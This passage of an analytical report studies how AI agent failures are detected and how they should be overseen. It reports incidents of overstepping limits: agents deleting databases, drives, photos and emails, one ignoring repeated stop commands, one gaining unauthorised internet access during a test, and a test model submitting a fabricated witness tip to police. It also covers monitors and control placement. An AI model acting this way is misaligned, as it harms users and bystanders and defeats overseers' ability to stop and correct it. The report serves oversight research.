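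In a related mistake, the summary counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it could report that every rule held when some had not been tested.

### Who noticed, and what the audit caught

A person reading the assistant's output discovered roughly 70% of the incidents. For example, the owner would notice that a digest looked shallow, or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The operators later set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output, with no programming allowed. They also had a language model review the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication and two of its own bugs, but it also wrongly reported that a complete text was cut off.

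The count includes only silent incidents, so it leaves out faults that tests caught. The 70% therefore doesn't show that people detect more faults than tests do. Wu also warns that the owner may be unusually attentive.

After the first 15 incidents, Wu asked whether the daily audit, which runs the governance checks, could have caught each one beforehand. It could not have prevented any of them, but it would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the audit did not check the relevant aspect of the system. The checks added afterwards would have fully or largely blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring.

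Selection affects the zero in the same way as the 70%, because the 15 exclude any failure the audit stopped. The 13 is a judgement by the people who wrote the new checks. Still, the contrast is plausible, since a check can only look for something its author has thought of. Writing down a lesson was not enough to prevent repeats. The operators added a missing line of code to one program, and two days later an automated tool made the same omission in eight others. After they turned a lesson into a scan of the whole codebase, they recorded no repeat of that fault, although the study ended too soon to show how long this would last.

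The study covers a single system, and that system's operators classified the failures. It also includes only failures that somebody eventually found, so the longest-running ones may still be undetected.

Other organisations may have nobody in the owner's position. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that legal staff at an aerospace company built without engineers. When someone asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working properly, and who would be alerted, nobody could answer. Even if nobody edits it, such an agent can get worse when a permission expires, a source document moves or the provider updates the model. Levy and Berger propose scheduled checks and a named owner for each agent. They have tested a prototype on only six scenarios, all of which they wrote themselves, so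 it is unknown whether it would shorten real delays.

### Loud and silent failures in model serving

An agent can also fail because of the software between it and the model. Many companies send requests through a gateway, a program that distributes them among several model providers. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) calls a gateway failure loud if ordinary monitoring shows it, for example through an error code or a crash. In a silent failure, the gateway returns HTTP 200, the standard code for success, with the wrong content. This is similar to gray failure, except that the user may not notice it either.

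Their catalogue has five cases, three loud and two silent. In one loud case, a provider had a brief outage and 100 agents retried at the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries exceeded the provider's rate limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently, with obvious errors.

One silent failure occurred in the researchers' own test software, which kept the histories of many conversations in shared memory. When two requests overlapped, one could overwrite the other's history, and the model then answered with fragments of someone else's conversation. The software preserved context almost perfectly with 5 simultaneous conversations, but its context-preservation score fell to about 28% with 100, even though every request still returned HTTP 200. The researchers found the fault only because they were already measuring whether the model remembered earlier turns.

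In the other silent case, a model called two tools at once and the gateway gave both calls the same index number. The receiving program joined their arguments into one invalid string and saved it in the conversation history. The next turn failed with an error about malformed data, so developers looked for a network problem.

This last failure was silent for one turn and loud afterwards, so whether it counts as silent or loud depends on when someone looks. It is more precise to say that it had a visibility delay of one turn. Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe gateway failures are silent, but five cases, two of them from their own tests, are too few to establish that. They explain more convincingly why silent failures last: teams investigate failures that set off an alarm, so bug trackers contain mostly loud ones.

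### What users could know, see, stop and undo

Public incident records cover many more systems in less detail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* selects 695 incidents between people and AI systems from two databases with 3,754 records. It sorts them into three stages and 12 failure modes, and one incident can have several modes. It also labels each incident by autonomy. A person took part in each step of low-autonomy incidents, while in high-autonomy incidents the system carried on between points of human involvement.

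| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **During interaction** | Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear origin of information | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| | Action beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
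| | No time to intervene | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | Behaviour drifts | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Authority extends beyond its purpose | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that what a person could know, see, stop and undo in each case depends heavily on how the system was deployed, not only on the model.

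When users of the programming tool Cursor wrote to customer support, an AI agent named "Sam" attributed a login bug to a company policy that did not exist. The answer came through an official channel, and some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

A user asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. In another case, an attacker gave a trading agent false instructions, and nobody saw the queue that held them until about $106,200 had left the account.

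A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a deceptive request, without needing approval. The log recorded the export only after the data had left.

Some agent failures are hard to undo. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but erased an entire drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin. Another agent was exploring a gym's booking system when it removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

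Undetected failures can spread widely before anyone acts. An agent from Lovable, an app-building service, wrote an access check with reversed logic that admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

According to the table's counts, people had no time to intervene in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones. Failures went undetected in 16% of the high-autonomy incidents and 25% of the low-autonomy ones. Public records favour dramatic incidents, so these figures don't show that autonomous agents fail more visibly. The researchers draw no conclusions about how common each mode is.

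The collection is also broader than this report's definition of an agent. It includes chatbots, Alexa speakers and a car on Autopilot, and it goes back to 2016. The researchers checked 280 of the records they had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in total. None of the 23 required a new failure mode, so the list of modes is probably more reliable than the counts. The databases do not record how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, or whether anyone could undo the harm.

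### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

One recent incident has dates for nearly every stage. In July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) doesn't name the organisations involved, but the police have confirmed that the site was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com.

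The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", but the page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. To catch this failure, an automatic check for broken rules would have had to classify a false witness statement as destructive.

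| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the action |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The notification date comes from the police statement quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The September date is less certain. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives it, citing a local television station.

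The first sign appeared in Anthropic's test logs and the police site's tip records on the day of the action, so the visibility delay was zero. The notice delay was 72 days for Anthropic and 81 for the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If the September date is right, nearly nine-tenths of the time before the police heard about the tip passed before Anthropic detected it.

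The police found the record of the false tip only after Anthropic told them about it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter kept a false lead from investigators, but it also hid the only evidence the police had. Anthropic could not have counted on that filter when it ran the test. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

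Another Anthropic incident went unnoticed for longer, around seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and found three, but the search missed the set containing this one. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

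Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic had kept the evidence all along, but finding one case depended on which transcripts it searched.

### Damage that its owner watched happen

The inbox deletion described at the start of this report was noticed almost immediately. An alignment director at Meta saw her OpenClaw agent begin deleting her Gmail messages and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*.

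She noticed at once but had no working stop command. In Philadelphia, by contrast, someone who read the log the next morning could have asked the police to discard the tip before anyone acted on it.

### When the legal reporting clocks start

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, however long after the incident that is.

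New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the deadline depends on what the developer knows. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, the clock starts when the developer learns of the incident or learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul, announcing the agreed amendments, described the deadline as 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred. The difference could matter when a company has found a suspicious log but is still investigating.

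A failure that nobody has discovered has no reporting deadline. If the Philadelphia tip had been a reportable incident under both the California and New York laws, the 72 days before Anthropic found it would not have counted toward either deadline. The deadlines would have been 13 October in California and 1 October in New York. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, but that alone would not have satisfied either law, because both require a report to the state.

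California's law almost certainly would not have required anyone to report the tip. It covers death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The inbox deletion and the incidents in Wu's assistant would not qualify either. Neither law requires reports from a company or person who only uses an agent built on someone else's model.

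A deadline that starts at discovery could reward a developer for not looking for incidents. California's law partly addresses this. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they identify critical safety incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, which helps when the first sign of an incident appears in someone else's system. But the law sets no limit on how long a developer may take to discover an incident.

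## Is the delay before a failure shows a better guide to oversight than task difficulty?

The reporting laws leave each company to decide how hard it looks for failures, and few companies can check everything their agents produce. The obvious approach is to check harder tasks more closely. They fail more often, and their results take more skill to judge, so a hurried reviewer is more likely to pass a bad one. A supervisor can also estimate difficulty before the work starts by asking how long a skilled person would need, but has no ready estimate of how long a mistake will stay hidden.

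The argument for using delay as the guide is that difficulty helps predict whether a task will fail but is of little use for predicting how much harm the failure will do. A failure that someone notices within an hour may do less harm than a smaller one that continues for months.

### How METR measures difficulty

The best-known measure of difficulty for agents is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half. In its usual form, the curve is

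$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would fail about 4% of one-hour tasks and half of all 27-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

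The time a task takes people only roughly predicts whether an AI will fail at it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range it rose steadily, so difficulty increases much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 to 30 minutes.

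The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure could then be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

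METR built the horizon to track what agents can do, not to assign reviewers. Its use for assigning reviewers is limited because METR chooses mainly tasks that a program can score. A failure on these tasks shows as soon as the run is scored, whether the task takes a person two minutes or two days. Real work often has no such scorer. In follow-up research, METR found that agents' results looked substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score, so some of the work that passed must have had faults that the program could not detect.

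### Counting the loss until someone notices

The case for delay is easiest to see as a formula. Suppose a failure does some damage at once and then more every hour until someone notices and stops it. The expected loss from a task is

$$E[\text{loss}] = p \times (L_0 + r \times T)$$

where $p$ is the chance of failure, $L_0$ the immediate loss, $r$ the loss per hour, and $T$ the number of hours until notice. Difficulty mainly affects $p$. Visibility delay and notice delay together make up $T$.

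In this invented example, a failure loses money at a steady hourly rate until someone notices it. A hard task fails 30% of the time and loses $100 an hour, but someone notices after an hour, so the expected loss is 30% of $100, or $30. An easy task fails 2% of the time and loses $10 an hour, but nobody notices for 60 days, or 1,440 hours. Each failure therefore costs $14,400, and the expected loss is $288. A supervisor who checked only the hard task would miss the larger expected loss.

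The result depends on the numbers. If someone noticed the easy task's failure within 150 hours, or about six days, its expected loss would be no larger than the hard task's. The two expected losses would also be equal if failure in the hard task caused an immediate loss of $860. The formula also assumes that harm grows at a steady rate, which is often false, as with the missing backups in Wu's system.

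### Severity, frequency and detectability

Engineers have combined these considerations for decades in failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and detectability. A detectability rating of 10 means the failure is almost impossible to detect in time. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures that have the highest numbers first.

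The method rightly gives extra weight to failures nobody can see, but multiplying the ratings is unsound because they are ranks. A 10 for detectability does not mean five times as long a delay as a 2. A team might rate the hard task 4 for severity, 8 for frequency and 2 for detectability, which gives 64, and the easy task 2, 3 and 10, which gives 60. The ratings reduce a 1,440-fold difference in delay to a fivefold one, and the hard task scores slightly higher even though its expected loss is about a tenth as large.

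Different risks can also receive the same number. A rare catastrophe rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detectability scores 60 too. Detectability ratings are often guesses, made by people who know which failure to look for. Because of such problems, the American and German car industries' joint handbook of 2019 stopped multiplying the ratings and instead used a table that puts severity first.

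Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a simpler version for agents. Their safety score is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A violation is a breach of a rule, such as changing a booking without permission, and its severity counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score doesn't include how long a violation goes unnoticed, so an incorrect refund counts the same whether the customer complains that day or an audit finds it a year later.

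Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average. Expected loss has the same weakness, since it is $500 for both a certain loss of $500 and a 1% chance of losing $50,000, even though only the $50,000 loss could close a small business.

### Evidence for each guide

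Two earlier results provide the main support for using delay as a guide. Software agents recovered more often, probably because of their projects' tests, and Wu found that how long an error went unnoticed was related to how it had escaped notice, not to the complexity of the code. Both results suggest that an agent's surroundings strongly affect how long a failure lasts, but neither study measured task difficulty directly.

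Delay may matter more as AI improves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This training rewards good results, so it is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. If that continues, training will remove failures more slowly when they take longer to show, and they will make up a growing share of those that remain.

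The best evidence that task difficulty is the better guide concerns how well monitors can judge an agent's work. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 20 language models to judge finished runs by other agents. People had labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The best judge, a version of Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but identified the first error, or its absence, in only 65.8% of runs.

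In each dataset, judges' accuracy in locating the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs, and their accuracy on individual steps was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower. Harder tasks generally take more steps, so this result supports reviewing them more carefully. But part of the drop in locating the first error occurs because longer runs have more steps to choose from. A random guess finds the right step one time in four in a four-step run and one time in sixteen in a sixteen-step run.

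The kind of task also matters, and length alone is a poor guide to how hard a run is to check. Fan and colleagues' customer-service runs averaged about 14 steps, while their runs on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, averaged between six and seven. Yet 17 of the 20 judges located first errors more accurately in the customer-service runs. This may be partly because more of those runs succeeded, and a judge also counts as correct when it flags nothing in a run without errors.

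The judges read each run after it had ended, so the benchmark measures how well they locate errors, not how long the errors took to show. However, judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, and Fan and colleagues attribute this mainly to steps whose value becomes clear only from what happens later.

### Has reliability risen with capability?

If agents became more dependable at the same rate as they became more capable, supervisors could safely stop checking easy work. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether this happens, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 simulated airline customer-service requests. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

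Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed a task that they had solved on another attempt, and many still had trouble when someone reworded the request. Recent models did, however, break fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong.

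This seems to contradict METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which credits the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The two may be using the word differently. Rabanser and colleagues try to separate reliability from accuracy, and score the consistency of a task's results as

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

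where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, just like one that always succeeds. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% success drops from 0.64 to 0, because its results have become unpredictable. It is more capable, and probably more reliable in METR's sense, but a supervisor has less idea what any given attempt will produce.

Overseers cannot assume that an agent capable of an easy task will do it correctly every time. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and includes no GPT-6 model, so newer agents may be more consistent.

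Its results by difficulty are mixed. As GAIA questions got harder, some agents became more consistent and others less. The agents' resistance to rewording and tool faults was not systematically linked to difficulty. Their confidence ratings were modestly less informative on harder questions, which suggests that failures on hard tasks are somewhat less visible in the agent's own output.

This is only weak evidence that difficulty and visibility delay are related. METR, Fan and colleagues, and Rabanser and colleagues all have some measure of difficulty, but none timed how long failures took to show, so none tested whether difficulty predicts that delay.

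A fairly simple test would be to time skilled people on the terminal tasks that Zhao and colleagues used and see whether the visibility delay grows with the time they take. Runs that never showed a sign of failure would have to stay in the analysis as censored observations.

### Objections to relying on delay

Nobody knows the delay in advance, but a supervisor can often set a lower limit on it. If a company sends invoices once a month and nobody checks the amounts before then, a rounding error can stay invisible for up to a month. Where checks already exist, supervisors can estimate the delay by planting faults and timing how long the checks take to catch them. Rough figures may be good enough, because delays range from seconds to months. These methods don't cover kinds of failure that nobody has imagined. A careful person reading difficult work may notice one of those, which is a point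 in favour of reviewing by difficulty.

**Adding a monitor shortens the delay**, which can mislead whoever updates the ranking. Suppose a nightly check catches the easy task's failure within 24 hours. The expected loss falls from $288 to $4.80, and the hard task, at $30, moves to the top of the list. A manager might then cancel the check, thinking the easy task no longer needs it, which would return the expected loss to $288. To decide whether to keep a monitor, the manager has to estimate the delay without it.

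Difficulty and delay may rise together. If they were closely linked, ranking tasks by either would give a similar order, and difficulty would be the better guide because it is easier to estimate. A link is plausible within a run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that perform long tasks, found a recurring pattern in which a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as a task needs more steps. If the only check comes at the end, an early mistake also takes longer to show in a long task. After hand-over, the link is less obvious. An easy change, such as adding a rounding rule, can fail unnoticed for months, while a difficult database migration may fail visibly on the first morning.

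A failure that costs $10,000 an hour usually gets noticed sooner than one that costs $10 an hour, so long delays may go with small hourly losses. If an owner noticed every failure once it had cost $1,000, slow and fast failures would cost the same, only the chance of failure would matter, and delay would be useless as a guide. But this applies only when the person who bears the loss is also the one watching. The developer of a flawed app may lose nothing while strangers read its users' records. Delay is therefore most informative when the harm falls on customers or other outsiders.

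### A rule that uses both

The expected-loss formula already contains both guides. The table applies it to four invented tasks.

| Invented task | Chance of failure | Immediate loss | Loss per hour | Hours until notice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a market study that guides spending | 40% | $0 | $5 | 720 | $1,440 |
| Make a large routine payment | 1% | $50,000 | $0 | 0 | $500 |
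| Add a rounding rule to a billing program | 2% | $0 | $10 | 1,440 | $288 |
| Migrate a busy database | 30% | $0 | $100 | 1 | $30 |

Ranking by the chance of failure puts the migration second and the payment last. Ranking by delay puts the rounding rule first and also puts the payment last, because everyone would notice at once that the money had gone. It is therefore sensible for supervisors to ask first whether an action could do serious, irreversible damage. If it could, the check has to come before the action, however easy the task is and however visible its failure would be. Supervisors can then rank the remaining tasks by multiplying the chance of failure, the loss per hour and the number of hours before someone notices.

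In line with this rule, Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents whose output takes effect without a person's approval. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. The tasks can be identical in both cases, but a person who reviews the assistant's output has a chance to see a failure before it does harm.

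A high expected loss doesn't by itself justify a check, because the check may not find the fault. Its value is the loss it prevents minus what it costs:

$$\text{value} = p \times q \times r \times (T - T') - c$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the check catches a failure, $T'$ is the number of hours before the failure is noticed if the check catches it, and $c$ is the cost of the check.

Suppose a $50 review of the rounding rule happens 24 hours after the work goes into use. If it always caught the fault, it would prevent an expected loss of about $283, so it pays for itself as long as it catches the fault at least 18% of the time. The same review of the migration could never pay for itself, because the total expected loss is $30.

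An ordinary review like those in *Looks Fine to Me* may not reach even 18%. Rerunning the billing program's existing tests would reveal little, but calculating by hand one invoice that ends in half a cent would expose the error in minutes.

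## Where should automated monitors sit, and what should they read?

An automated monitor's chance of catching a fault depends on where it sits and what it reads. In the wrong-directory run, a monitor that compared the current directory with the task's instructions could have raised an alarm 20 steps before one that read only error messages.

A developer can put a monitor in any of five places:

| Position | Failures it can see | Can it act within the fix window? | Main cost |
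|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Malformed, forbidden or destructive actions | Yes, even if the window is zero | Writing the rules, waiting, and wrongly blocked actions |
| After each step | Error messages, loops, departures from the requirements | Only if the window outlasts the step | A check at every step, and false alarms that add up |
| At the end of a run | False claims of success, mistakes that the whole log exposes | No, but it can hold back the result | Reading a long log |
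| At hand-over | Work that differs from what the user asked for | No, but it can act before others rely on the work | Independent tests or sources |
| In the receiving system | Duplicates, invalid requests, clashes with outside records | Sometimes, by refusing the request | Another organisation's cooperation |

### Before an action

A monitor between the agent and its tools reads each call the agent proposes and can block it. Only this position works when the fix window is zero, as it often was in Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs.

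The monitors that use the least compute check only the format of a tool call, so they let through a correctly written order for the wrong item. Fixed rules can also restrict what a call does, for example by forbidding an agent to delete anything outside its project folder. Wang and colleagues note that such rules are reliable for the actions they cover, but they miss hazards the rule writers did not foresee and may block legitimate work. A second language model can judge less predictable actions, but it requires an extra model call each time and accepts some dangerous actions.

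A monitor often can't judge a command by its wording alone. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' study ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The same command would have been harmless in a directory of temporary files, so a monitor would have had to check the directory's contents. Rahman and colleagues report that a search for suspicious text patterns would miss 77% of the 65 unsafe actions in their audit. That figure is hard to reconcile with their description of the audit, which says they used a keyword scan to find candidate actions.

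A developer can also hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue until they pass a check. This lengthens the fix window but delays the work. It fails if something changes between the check and the release, for example if the tests pass on one version of a program and the team ships the next.

### After each step

Once an action has run, a monitor can also read its result, which helps most when the result is an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put a single fault into the tools that six language models used on 24 multi-step tasks. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others made the tool return a believable but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

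The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, partly because the test environments produced real errors. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference.

Kraishan tested agents, mostly small or older models, not separate monitors. But a monitor that checks only for error messages would also miss a wrong account balance that produces no error message. To catch it, the monitor needs something to compare the balance with, such as the previous balance and the transactions since.

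Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor that reads the whole run so far. They took 600 of their runs, half of which had failed, and cut them off at various points to get 2,659 partial runs. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each partial run without seeing how the full run ended and judged whether it had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time (precision), but it flagged at most 28.8% of the partial runs that had locked in (recall).

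It reached 28.8% when it had the task's core requirements. With only the task's name, its recall was 18.2%. The gain varied with the cause of the failure:

| Cause of the failure | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
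| **All causes** | **18.2%** | **28.8%** |

Zhao and colleagues call a failure self-revealing if a monitor can detect it from the agent's behaviour alone. For example, an agent that keeps trying to reach an unavailable server is visibly stuck, whatever its task. They call a failure specification-relative if detecting it also requires the task's requirements. If an agent saves its results as a PDF, a monitor can recognise the mistake only if it has read the user's request for a spreadsheet. Requirements are easy to supply, so there is little reason to withhold them from a monitor.

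Even with the requirements, the monitor was too late for most rescues. Its median lead time before lock-in was zero, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point. This is partly because it had to judge whether the run had already locked in, so a warning before lock-in was wrong by that standard. A monitor that looked for any uncorrected mistake might give earlier warnings, probably with more false alarms. But the median fix window in these runs was one step, which leaves little time for any monitor that waits for a result.

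### Does a monitor recognise failing runs or hard tasks?

Other monitors appear to do much better, and their developers often report an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. This is the same metric as the AUC in Roth's leakage experiments, but here it measures how well a monitor ranks failed runs as riskier than successful ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can reach such a score just by telling hard tasks from easy ones.

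In their example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A program that uses only each task's failure rate, and no information from the runs themselves, assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second. Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful ones makes 100 pairs. The failed run has the higher risk in 81 pairs, the lower risk in one, and the same risk in 18, which count half. The program's AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though it can't distinguish failed runs from successful runs of the same task.

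In real benchmarks, almost every pair compares different tasks or different models. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which the same model attempts the same task, the overall score is

$$A_{\text{overall}} = w \, A_{\text{same task}} + (1 - w) \, A_{\text{different}}$$

In the researchers' main data, $w$ was at most 0.00068, so a monitor that went from guessing to perfect judgement on attempts at the same task would raise its overall score by only about 0.0003.

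When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts at the same task by the same model, monitors that read the early part of a run mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. In one collection of coding runs the score rose to 0.65 after 20 turns, and in another it stayed at chance. In their simulations of agents with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's same-task score was roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to spend the budget on worked better than stopping runs early.

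Task difficulty is therefore useful for deciding where to allocate computing time, but a supervisor cannot use it to determine whether a particular run has gone wrong. The threshold of 0.84 concerns wasted computation, so it doesn't apply to a monitor that prevents harm, where stopping one database deletion can justify many needless interruptions.

Zhao and colleagues' monitor probably responded to the runs, not just to how hard the tasks were. It flagged few failing runs before lock-in and many more afterwards, and a task doesn't become harder at lock-in.

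### At the end of a run

A monitor that waits until the agent stops can read the complete log. Rahman and colleagues gave finished runs to six language models and asked each to find the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on failed software runs, finding it in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on failed terminal runs, with 32.3%. The models often came close, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of software runs. A developer can use an answer that close to decide where to start reading, but it may not identify the right checkpoint to return to.

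The judges seemed better at deciding whether a run contained a mistake at all, but their best scores were only slightly higher than they would have got by flagging every run. Their best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 69.9% for software runs and 88.2% for terminal runs. Flagging every run would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%, because about half of the software runs and three-quarters of the terminal runs in the benchmark had failed.

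Individual judges also erred in different directions. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the failures, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 31.7%, and a third of its alarms were still false.

Purpose-built tools can help locate failures. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that its AgentRx framework was 23.6 percentage points more accurate at this than prompted language models. Rahman and colleagues trained a model specifically to locate failures.

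### How Scout learned to find mistakes

Their model, Scout, has 4 billion parameters, which makes it far smaller than the judges. Rahman and colleagues trained it in two stages on 1,904 software and terminal runs in which every step had a label, correct or incorrect:

1. **Imitation.** Gemini 3 Flash received each run with its labels and wrote an explanation of why each step was right or wrong. The researchers kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched the labels. Scout learned to produce similar explanations without seeing the labels.
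2. **Reinforcement learning.** Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and the training rewarded those whose verdicts matched the labels.

The reward had to discourage a lazy strategy. More than 90% of the steps were correct, so a model could approve everything and seldom be wrong. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout approves and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it catches. Approving everything gives $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$. The average of the two is 0.5, a decent reward for catching nothing, but their product is 0. The researchers therefore used the product. For a failed run, the full reward was

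$$r = 0.7 \, R_c R_i + 0.3 \, v$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout correctly judges that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it can locate any mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the larger judges, including in bioinformatics runs, a field it had not trained on. They then used it to choose among several attempts at the same task:

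| Tasks solved | One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Gemini 3 Flash chooses | Scout chooses |
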